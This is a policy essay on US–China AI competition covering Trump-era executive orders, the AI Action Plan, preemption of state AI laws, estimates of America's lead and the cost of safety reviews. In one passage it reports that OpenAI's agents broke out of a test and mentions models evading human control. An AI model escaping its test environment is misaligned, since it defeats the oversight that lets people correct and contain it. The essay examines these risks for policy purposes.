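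There is some evidence for the first steps of this process. The Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially including the Taiwan Strait. A remark made at a meeting in Shanghai also matches the mechanism exactly, though it is only one person's. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the meeting when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She recalls a Chinese participant saying that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

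The rest of the prediction fits poorly with the critics' other claim, that China is not sprinting to AGI. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017 and have restricted its access to chips since 2022. If such talk tends to start a sprint, it has had years to do so. The critics can answer that the effect is slow, or that Chinese leaders will respond only once they believe in AGI themselves. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold. The self-fulfilling race is a reasonable forecast, but it has not happened so far.

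The effects of race rhetoric are also hard to separate from the effects of the policies. A Chinese official whose country can't buy advanced chips has a reason to respond whether or not Americans call the competition a race, so dropping the metaphor while keeping the export controls might change little.

Harding recommends the space race as a better model, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a system of rules. The dates support her, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing. But this also suggests that the critics don't need to win the argument about whether a race exists, because the two countries agreed on limits while they really were racing.

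### Power without AGI

Some writers think the AGI race is real, or soon will be. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and another between the superpowers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the contest will intensify as AGI comes closer. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that being first is such a large advantage that each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other win. The essay infers what governments will do from the size of that advantage. The inference fails if Chinese leaders do not believe in the advantage, and their plans suggest that so far they mostly don't.

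A better reply to the critics holds whether or not China wants AGI. Dario Amodei has argued that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. With its large industrial base, it might then take "a commanding lead on the global stage". A government that puts AI into every factory for economic reasons will also have it in the factories that make drones and ships, so on this view the AI+ Initiative should not reassure Americans.

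This reply is persuasive about the danger, but it changes which policies would help. If power comes from using AI widely, getting the United States' armed forces and industries to use it well matters more than a few months' lead in the best model. Requiring developers to test a frontier model before release would have little effect on how quickly the army learns to use the previous one. The reply therefore supports the claim that states compete but weakens part of the case for postponing safety rules.

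The other good reply is that intentions can change faster than capacity. Leaders can quickly decide to pursue AGI, but power stations, chip factories and skilled research teams take years to build, and China is acquiring all of these for ordinary economic reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this point in 2024, writing that China would be a formidable opponent if and when its government mobilised. A second Lowy Institute essay questions whether superintelligence would bring decisive advantage, but still considers Chinese labs well placed to follow closely if American ones get there. An American official would be unwise to assume that China's aims in 2030 will match those in its last five-year plan.

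But rules can change quickly too. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. A government worried about a sudden Chinese mobilisation could require testing now and suspend the requirement if the mobilisation came. Its companies couldn't recover the months they had already lost, so this works only if the rules delay them only slightly. The government would also need to notice the change early. The obvious warning signs would be the ones that critics looked for and did not find: Beijing taking control of computing power, much tighter secrecy around its labs, or spending on the American scale.

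## What the framing has changed in American law and what it leaves out

President Trump gave no reason related to China or an AI race when he revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it in one line of a list of 78 measures. Trump justified the list as a whole by objecting to diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism".

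Three days later, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the competitive reason. Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", though he named no rival country and also wanted AI to be free from ideological bias. Officials had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy. They could keep a measure that served national security, which the policy also mentions, but they had no instruction to consider what harm a measure prevented.

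Rivalry became the official reason for revoking Biden's order only after Trump had revoked it. By December 2025 he was saying he had done so "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179, which he signed after the revocation. Rivalry may still have been a motive from the start, since David Sacks had complained that Biden's order ignored what China would do.

Competition played a different part in each of the main federal moves on AI rules up to March 2026:

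| Measure | Legal effect | Part played by the competitive argument |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Ended the federal reporting duty for large training runs | Not stated; the administration added it later |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Agencies had to undo actions that conflicted with AI dominance | Main stated reason, alongside ideological bias |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | None, because the Senate removed it | One of several reasons that supporters gave |
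| Executive order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and funding conditions | Overall reason, with three more specific complaints |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | None unless Congress acts on it | One of several stated reasons |

### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also called for a plan within 180 days. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its 103 recommendations fall under three headings:

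- **Innovation:** agencies should remove regulations that hinder AI, support models that anyone can download and modify, and speed up the use of AI in business and government.
- **Infrastructure:** the government should issue permits for data centres faster and help to expand the electricity supply and chip manufacturing.
- **Diplomacy and security:** the Commerce Department should help companies sell complete packages of American AI to allies, while tightening export controls on rivals.

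The plan therefore combines diffusion with denial. It also contains more safety work than its title suggests. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the White House accepts that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a particular output), control, and robustness against attack. It also wants government testbeds, a better science of evaluation, and at least two meetings a year at which agencies and researchers share what they have learned.

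Much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also to look for back doors in foreign models.

The White House justifies this work mostly in competitive terms. It argues that models people understand better will be more useful to the armed forces, and that because America leads, dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The second argument partly supports the premise that the leader is best placed to handle the risks, since the leader sees them first. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would want many of the same tests, but would also want CAISI to be able to delay a model when a test finds something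 alarming, a power the plan does not give it.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August 2026 officials had completed 7 of the plan's recommendations, partly implemented 54 and were working on 9. It could not verify progress on the other 33. Most of the evidence was paperwork such as guidance and requests for information. The three published CAISI assessments that the audit cites are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), though CAISI may have tested American models privately.

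### What the plan leaves out

An official who cared mainly about preventing harm would also look in the plan for binding duties on developers, incident reporting, emergency powers, and some treatment of job losses and of losing control of AI. The plan includes some of these.

The White House plan covers job losses in detail, though critics may think it does too little. It has the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau study how AI affects employment and wages, sets up a research hub in the Labor Department, and directs available money to retraining.

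The plan prepares the government to respond to incidents but doesn't require anyone to report them. It calls for AI expertise in emergency response teams, revised cybersecurity playbooks, and a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats. It also says agencies should "encourage" people to share information about vulnerabilities. The plan would not have required a developer to tell anyone if its agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did a year later.

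Binding duties on developers are also missing. The plan's strictest safety rule applies instead to institutions that receive federal research money, which would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this rather than relying on their assurances. Thirteen months later, the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule with that enforcement, although it acknowledges that some of the work may be secret.

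The plan's one condition for developers who want to sell language models to the government is that their systems be objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". The White House could have required safety tests in the same contracts. That would have been a mild requirement, because companies that did not want the business could have ignored it. The competitive argument does not explain why officials thought contracts were a suitable way to control a model's opinions but not its ability to attack computer networks.

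The only emergency clause would give the Defense Department priority access to computing power during a national emergency. That access would help the military use more AI in a war but would not help anyone shut down a dangerous model.

The recommendations do not name loss of control as a danger, although Biden's order included models that could evade human control. The research on control and interpretability would still help with it. The White House presents unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, which is a real but narrower problem.

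Competitiveness framing alone can't account for these gaps, since Biden used it too and still put duties on developers. The plan differs in its premise that regulation would make the country lose its lead. It states that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to stay ahead.

### From a moratorium to lawsuits

Three weeks before the plan appeared, Congress rejected a much blunter measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House had passed the ban as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

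Cruz had argued for a light touch by pointing to China, but also to the growth that followed an earlier moratorium on internet taxes. Other supporters cited the cost of inconsistent laws. The Action Plan was softer. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, but not to interfere with "prudent laws". In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to block state enforcement, but that attempt also failed.

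Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. It also says that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some state laws put ideological bias into models, and that some reach beyond state borders.

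The order gave the administration several ways to pressure states. The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" laws, and states with listed laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. Agencies could make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. The head of the Federal Communications Commission had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

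Reporting laws are among the targets, since the Commerce Department had to identify any law that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Yet disclosure requirements are the early rules that slow companies least. Trump told his advisers to leave child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI out of the preemption they proposed to Congress, but he did not exempt frontier safety.

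An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed every federal preemption move since that December, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the federal government can make it hard for a state to keep a law. According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI law the same day the Justice Department joined a case against it. Three days later the court blocked enforcement completely, and by June the state's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement.

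The Colorado law addressed algorithmic discrimination, and Trump's order had singled it out as an example of ideological bias. Although the order began with the AI race, in this case it mostly served a different aim. Removing the law may save some companies money, but it probably does little to help an American developer train a better frontier model than a Chinese one.

### A framework without a federal regulator

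The December order also called for a legislative recommendation, which became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, and decide where data centres go. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. They also could not punish a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model.

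Competitiveness is only one of the administration's stated reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) reports that Sacks summarised the administration's principles as "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Competitiveness matters most for frontier safety because the framework uses it to justify overriding state laws.

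The framework gives Congress little guidance on what should replace the state laws. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. On frontier models, its only recommendation is that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them and plan for their dangers. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* infers that the administration would like Congress to stop states from regulating AI development without regulating it federally. If Congress did this, the frontier laws in California and New York would probably fall with nothing to replace them.

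### Does preemption need a rival?

The best defence of preemption is the cost of complying with different state laws. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, counts 1,500 AI bills in the last round of state legislative sessions, some of which contradict federal policy. It argues that a company selling an AI service nationwide should not have to deal with fifty sets of definitions and disclosure requirements. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* also presents a single standard as a way to face China in an "AI Cold War".

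The cost argument does not depend on China, since a company that has to redesign a product for each state wastes money whoever its competitors are. How much it wastes depends on how different the laws are. The problem is probably serious for businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or set insurance prices, because states may define discrimination or a high-risk decision differently.

Conflict between state laws is a much smaller problem for frontier models. The laws in California and New York are nearly the same, and a developer can meet both states' deadlines for incident reports by always using the shorter one. The problem could grow if more states pass their own laws.

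The cost argument also doesn't determine how strict a national standard should be. Congress could end the patchwork of state laws by requiring every frontier developer to undergo an independent audit, or by requiring almost nothing. Supporters of the White House's "minimally burdensome" standard therefore need another reason, such as the fear of losing the lead or the belief that rules should wait for evidence of harm. Replacing state laws with no federal rule at all requires an even stronger reason, because supporters must show that no rule is better than several.

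The case for preemption therefore doesn't depend on a foreign rival, but a light or empty federal standard is harder to defend without one. Rivalry can also support strict federal rules. If frontier models affect foreign policy and national security, as the White House says, that is a good reason for the federal government rather than California to regulate them, but hardly a reason to leave them unregulated.

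### How the argument works in Congress

Senators were using some of this language before Trump returned to office. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, looking for beliefs that industry and senators shared.

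The study identifies three claims: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' AI promotes American values. Leach calls the last one "AI nationalism". For example, William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to balance concerns about national security and abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned them against copying China's rules. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

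Leach argues that these beliefs make strict regulation seem futile or even un-American. The examples show how this could happen. If the choice is between an American approach and a Chinese one, a senator who proposes licensing has to explain why it isn't Chinese before anyone discusses whether it would work. The examples also show that Democrats used the framing, as Maria Cantwell later did.

The study is weaker on where the framing came from. Leach says that industry witnesses introduced it and senators then took it up, but Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified. He may have heard the idea from companies elsewhere, or from the foreign-policy debate, where it had been used for years. Leach also gives representative quotations instead of counting how often each belief appeared, so readers can't tell whether nationalism dominated the hearings or came up occasionally.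 The framing affected which rules seemed acceptable, but it did not rule out regulation. Gupta said in the same passage that "something needs to be done".

A draft bill from 2026 shows the same thing. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and had co-sponsors from both parties, and that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. Trahan promised that it would not smother innovation and would let America "set the global standard on AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

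The bill would override some state laws for three years and, in return, create federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that frontier developers would have to file reports and undergo third-party audits, whistleblowers would be protected, and companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties. California's law does not require third-party audits.

Even so, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He called it the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety but thought it would override too many state laws. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that states would lose their powers immediately, before some of the federal testing and oversight systems existed. This concern is reasonable, and Congress could address it by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement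 takes effect.

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Action Plan has no such emergency power, though a government that learned of the danger late might not have time to use it. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, partly because it would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

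### What the midterms change

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and they take control in January 2027. It is hard to tell how much voters' views on AI contributed to the result. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well, but that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The result suggests that politicians can support stricter rules without voters punishing them, but it doesn't show that most voters demand such rules.

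The new majority can choose which bills get a vote, so another moratorium without federal duties is unlikely. Passing strict rules will be harder because Trump can veto them, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him. The Obernolte–Trahan draft at least shows that some Republicans will accept duties on developers in exchange for preemption.

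If the two sides can't agree, state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Oversight is easier, because congressional committees can demand documents from AI companies without the president's signature. They could ask for the incident records that no federal law requires developers to report.

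## How long a lead lasts and how much safety rules cost it

Supporters of a light federal standard fear that the United States would lose its lead under stricter rules. Whether that fear is justified depends on how long a lead lasts and how much delay the rules cause.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines a similar argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race. He asks whether removing safety rules would make a country more secure, and says that it would only if three assumptions hold:

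1. A burst of speed without rules gives a country a lead that rivals cannot quickly close.
2. Rules delay developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first makes a country safer by more than fast, lightly governed AI endangers it.

Abiri calls the claim about delay the "low drag assumption", which is confusing because the claim is that rules cause a lot of drag. He rejects all three assumptions. On security, he thinks AI spreads so quickly that a country which rushes out models without safeguards soon gives its enemies the same tools for disinformation, cyberattacks and eventually biological weapons. Much of this argument would fail if the leading country could keep its technology to itself for ten years.

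### How far ahead the United States is

Abiri's main evidence comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese one. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri argues that the gap narrowed because AI gets cheaper very quickly, developers publish much of their work, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

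The gap on Arena has since stopped shrinking. It was 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), which took the figure from Stanford University's AI Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464.

These percentages are a poor measure because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players means anything. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent without any model changing. A difference of 39 points means voters would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage, but it only shows which answers people like in conversation. Several American companies are just as close to one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top four within 25 points.

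Officials usually estimate the lead in months. Scott Bessent estimated three to six, and in June 2026 David Sacks warned that overregulation could lose a lead of six to nine, as Moriarty reported. In October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan added that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety, so he and Sacks drew opposite conclusions from similar estimates. In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

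The government's own testers have published a method. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and test questions as an exam. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimates every θ and δ from the results, then looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report.

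The choice of tests therefore changed the estimate by six months. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on one mathematics contest, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs into another programming language, and 32 percent to 71 on hacking problems. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, because developers can prepare more easily for public tests than for private ones, and CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. However, the figure averages five fields, and the gap in each field can be quite different.

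Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the size of a lead depends on the task measured. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), it scored 1,543 points on a test of office work such as spreadsheets and presentations, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the best models at cyberattacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that its overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Someone worried about cyberwarfare would therefore see a large American lead where someone worried about lost customers would see almost none.

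The lead in cyberattacks may not last either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that models with openly available weights were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot's next model, released in October, matched one that Anthropic had released in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that the model also overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index. But Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

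Abiri is therefore right that rivals match any particular American model, usually in well under a year. But American companies have kept releasing better ones, so the United States has stayed ahead for years, apart from a brief tie on Arena in early 2025. The lead is small, as Sacks says, but it has been fairly stable.

### Computing power and adoption

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Wang estimates that it has about seven times as much as China, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a figure of ten times. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of just over six.

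In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that, how much power the buildings could use and how many chips they could hold. They estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of the range is only about 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

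China has much less computing power than the United States but is only months behind. RAND explains this by noting that even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can still train a good model, but it can't run as many copies or try as many experiments. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company. It judges that China could match a training run on about 100,000 chips, roughly the size of Horinger, but notes that a single frontier model might need millions by 2030. If so, China's shortage will matter more each year.

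The lead in computing power also depends on what Washington allows companies to sell to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200 chips there in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government worried about its lead should probably examine its chip export policy before it examines a testing requirement.

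Adoption is harder to compare. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, many Chinese companies release their models' weights to win users at home and abroad, and The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Robots are an imperfect sign of AI use, but a country can be behind in models and ahead in applying them. Sacks defines winning as market share, which his six-to-nine-month estimate does not measure.

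### What a review would cost

Pre-release review is the safety rule whose effect on a lead is easiest to calculate, because the length of the review can be compared with the length of the lead. Sacks's six to nine months are about 180 to 270 days, and Bessent's lowest estimate, three months, is about 90. The table gives the length of a review as a share of each lead.

| Length of review | Lead of 90 days | Lead of 180 days | Lead of 270 days |
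|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 90 days | 100% | 50% | 33% |

By Sacks's figures, a 90-day review would equal a third to a half of the American lead, and a 30-day review would equal 11 to 17 percent. Losing half the lead would be serious, but these shares are upper bounds on the loss if the reviewers finish on time and the developer can keep working while it waits.

A 90-day review delays a model's release rather than the research behind it. During the review, the developer can train its next model and use the finished one internally. *America First*, an essay on slowing AI development, likewise argues that slower public releases need not mean much slower progress inside a company. The developer does lose three months of sales and of learning from customers, which matters more to a small company than to a large one.

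The delay also need not accumulate. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, in months 0, 6 and 12. If each review takes three months, it releases the models in months 3, 9 and 15, each three months late. The third would be nine months late only if the company had to wait for each review to finish before starting on the next model.

If safety rules delayed an American model, followers would often be delayed too, because Chinese developers can't easily copy a model through distillation until they can use it. A September 2026 analysis, summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), compared the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does. The analysis cited Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who attributes China's reliance on copying to a shortage of computing power.

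The comparison exaggerates, because the skier has an engine too. Brookings points out that copying improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers publish real innovations. If a share *c* of China's progress depends on released American models, a delay of *d* days costs the United States roughly:

(1 − *c*) × *d*

If *c* were one half, a 90-day review would shorten Sacks's lead by 45 days, or 17 to 25 percent. Nobody has a reliable value for *c*. *America First* cites one researcher's rough estimate of what contributes to Chinese progress, but its writer doesn't know how confident that researcher is. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that American companies are trying to stop the copying, so *c* may also be falling. If they succeed, China will catch up more slowly, but a review will slow its progress less.

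A safety rule could make up for some or all of the delay it causes by preventing a single setback. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is a better argument for safety checks during development than for a review just before release, which comes too late to save a training run.

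Those checks are also the ones that slow research directly, as OpenAI said its new safeguards had done, and the table does not include that slowdown.

### Whether rules slow innovation

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed up innovation. His argument follows the Porter hypothesis, which holds that a well-designed environmental standard prompts inventions worth more than the cost of complying. His broadest evidence is a review of 58 international studies, which he says confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". He also credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the boom in electric cars.

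He is more cautious in his footnotes. In one, he summarises the founding paper's argument that such inventions can offset the cost "partially or more than fully", and a partial offset still leaves a cost. In another, he describes a literature review which concluded that effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can encourage cleaner technology. Small effects support the case for regulation, but they do not show that rules help a country win a race.

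The comparison with AI is also loose. An emissions limit gives carmakers a reason to invent a product they had neglected, and the benefit can take years to appear. Requiring companies to test AI for dangerous abilities might similarly improve methods of testing and control, but this would not necessarily make the models more capable, and officials measure the lead by capability. California's mandate also applied to every large carmaker selling there, including foreign ones, whereas an American testing rule would not apply to a Chinese company that released its model only in China.

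Abiri's examples from other industries are more relevant, because they involve official approval:

- **Finance:** Britain's financial regulator lets companies test products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. But this compares two kinds of regulation, and says little about how fast the companies would have moved with none.
- **Medicines:** the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms. Money and deadlines evidently make regulators faster, yet 9.9 months is still longer than Sacks's whole estimate of the lead.
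- **Banking:** Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and weighed most on small ones.

Abiri also has evidence on AI itself, from China. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. He uses this to counter Sacks's suggestion that Chinese companies develop AI free of rules. The correction is fair, but the case also shows that a review can cause a delay as long as the entire lead. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks.

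Senator Ted Cruz blamed Europe's slower growth partly on heavy regulation. Abiri cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes the technology gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Bradford accepts, however, that digital rules impose real costs on smaller firms.

This evidence shows that the delay from safety rules depends on how a government designs and staffs them, and that a well-run review can take only weeks. It doesn't show that frontier AI rules would speed up development. It is enough to reject the claim that any safety rule would lose the lead, but not to assume that every rule would cause little delay.

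### If AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Abiri is that a few months could be decisive if AI takes over AI research. If the leader is six months ahead when its models start to make research five times as fast, it will complete what would once have taken 30 months before its rival reaches the same point. The rival may then speed up by the same factor, but it will still be six months behind, a gap now equal to those 30 months of progress.

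Several groups expect something like this soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still behind. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects more computing power to produce better AI and further breakthroughs, which would make it increasingly hard for others to catch up. Abiri concedes that giving up regulation for a year of superiority "might prove rational" if that year brought decisive benefits. He thinks rivals would catch up sooner, but his evidence comes mostly from 2023 to 2025, before AI did much of the research.

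This reply makes a lasting advantage more plausible, but it is a weak argument against pre-release review. A company whose AI is improving itself can continue that work during the review, because it can use the model internally without releasing it. It may not want to release the model at all, since rivals could copy it.

The reply is a much better argument against rules that slow research itself. If research were moving at five times the usual speed, a three-month halt would lose 15 months of progress at the old pace. Parrack still thinks the United States can limit research without losing its lead, because its real advantage is computing power, which he estimates at nine times China's. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, research speed would grow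 roughly with the square root of computing power, so an American company that gave up half of its computing power would still have 1.75 times as much as its rival and do research about 1.3 times as fast.

That calculation depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. If computing power already gave American companies such an advantage in speed, their lead should have been growing quickly, and it has not. Copying may partly explain why, and Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. China could also pool its chips in a single project while American companies continued to divide theirs.

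Parrack's point about theft is harder to dispute. A six-month lead, however valuable it becomes, disappears at once if a rival steals the model's weights, and he says American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. Requiring them to do so would cost money and probably slow their work, but it would help the country keep its lead.

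## Whether racing makes an AI disaster more likely

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. The fifth premise of the lead-first argument is that the leader is best placed to handle the risks, so rules can wait until the lead is secure. Researchers have tested this idea with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of their models, a close race makes a disaster more likely. A large lead can make one less likely, but only under conditions that advocates of the lead-first argument seldom state.

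### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later researchers have built on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, so the losing teams' precautions don't make the winner's AI any safer.

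A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

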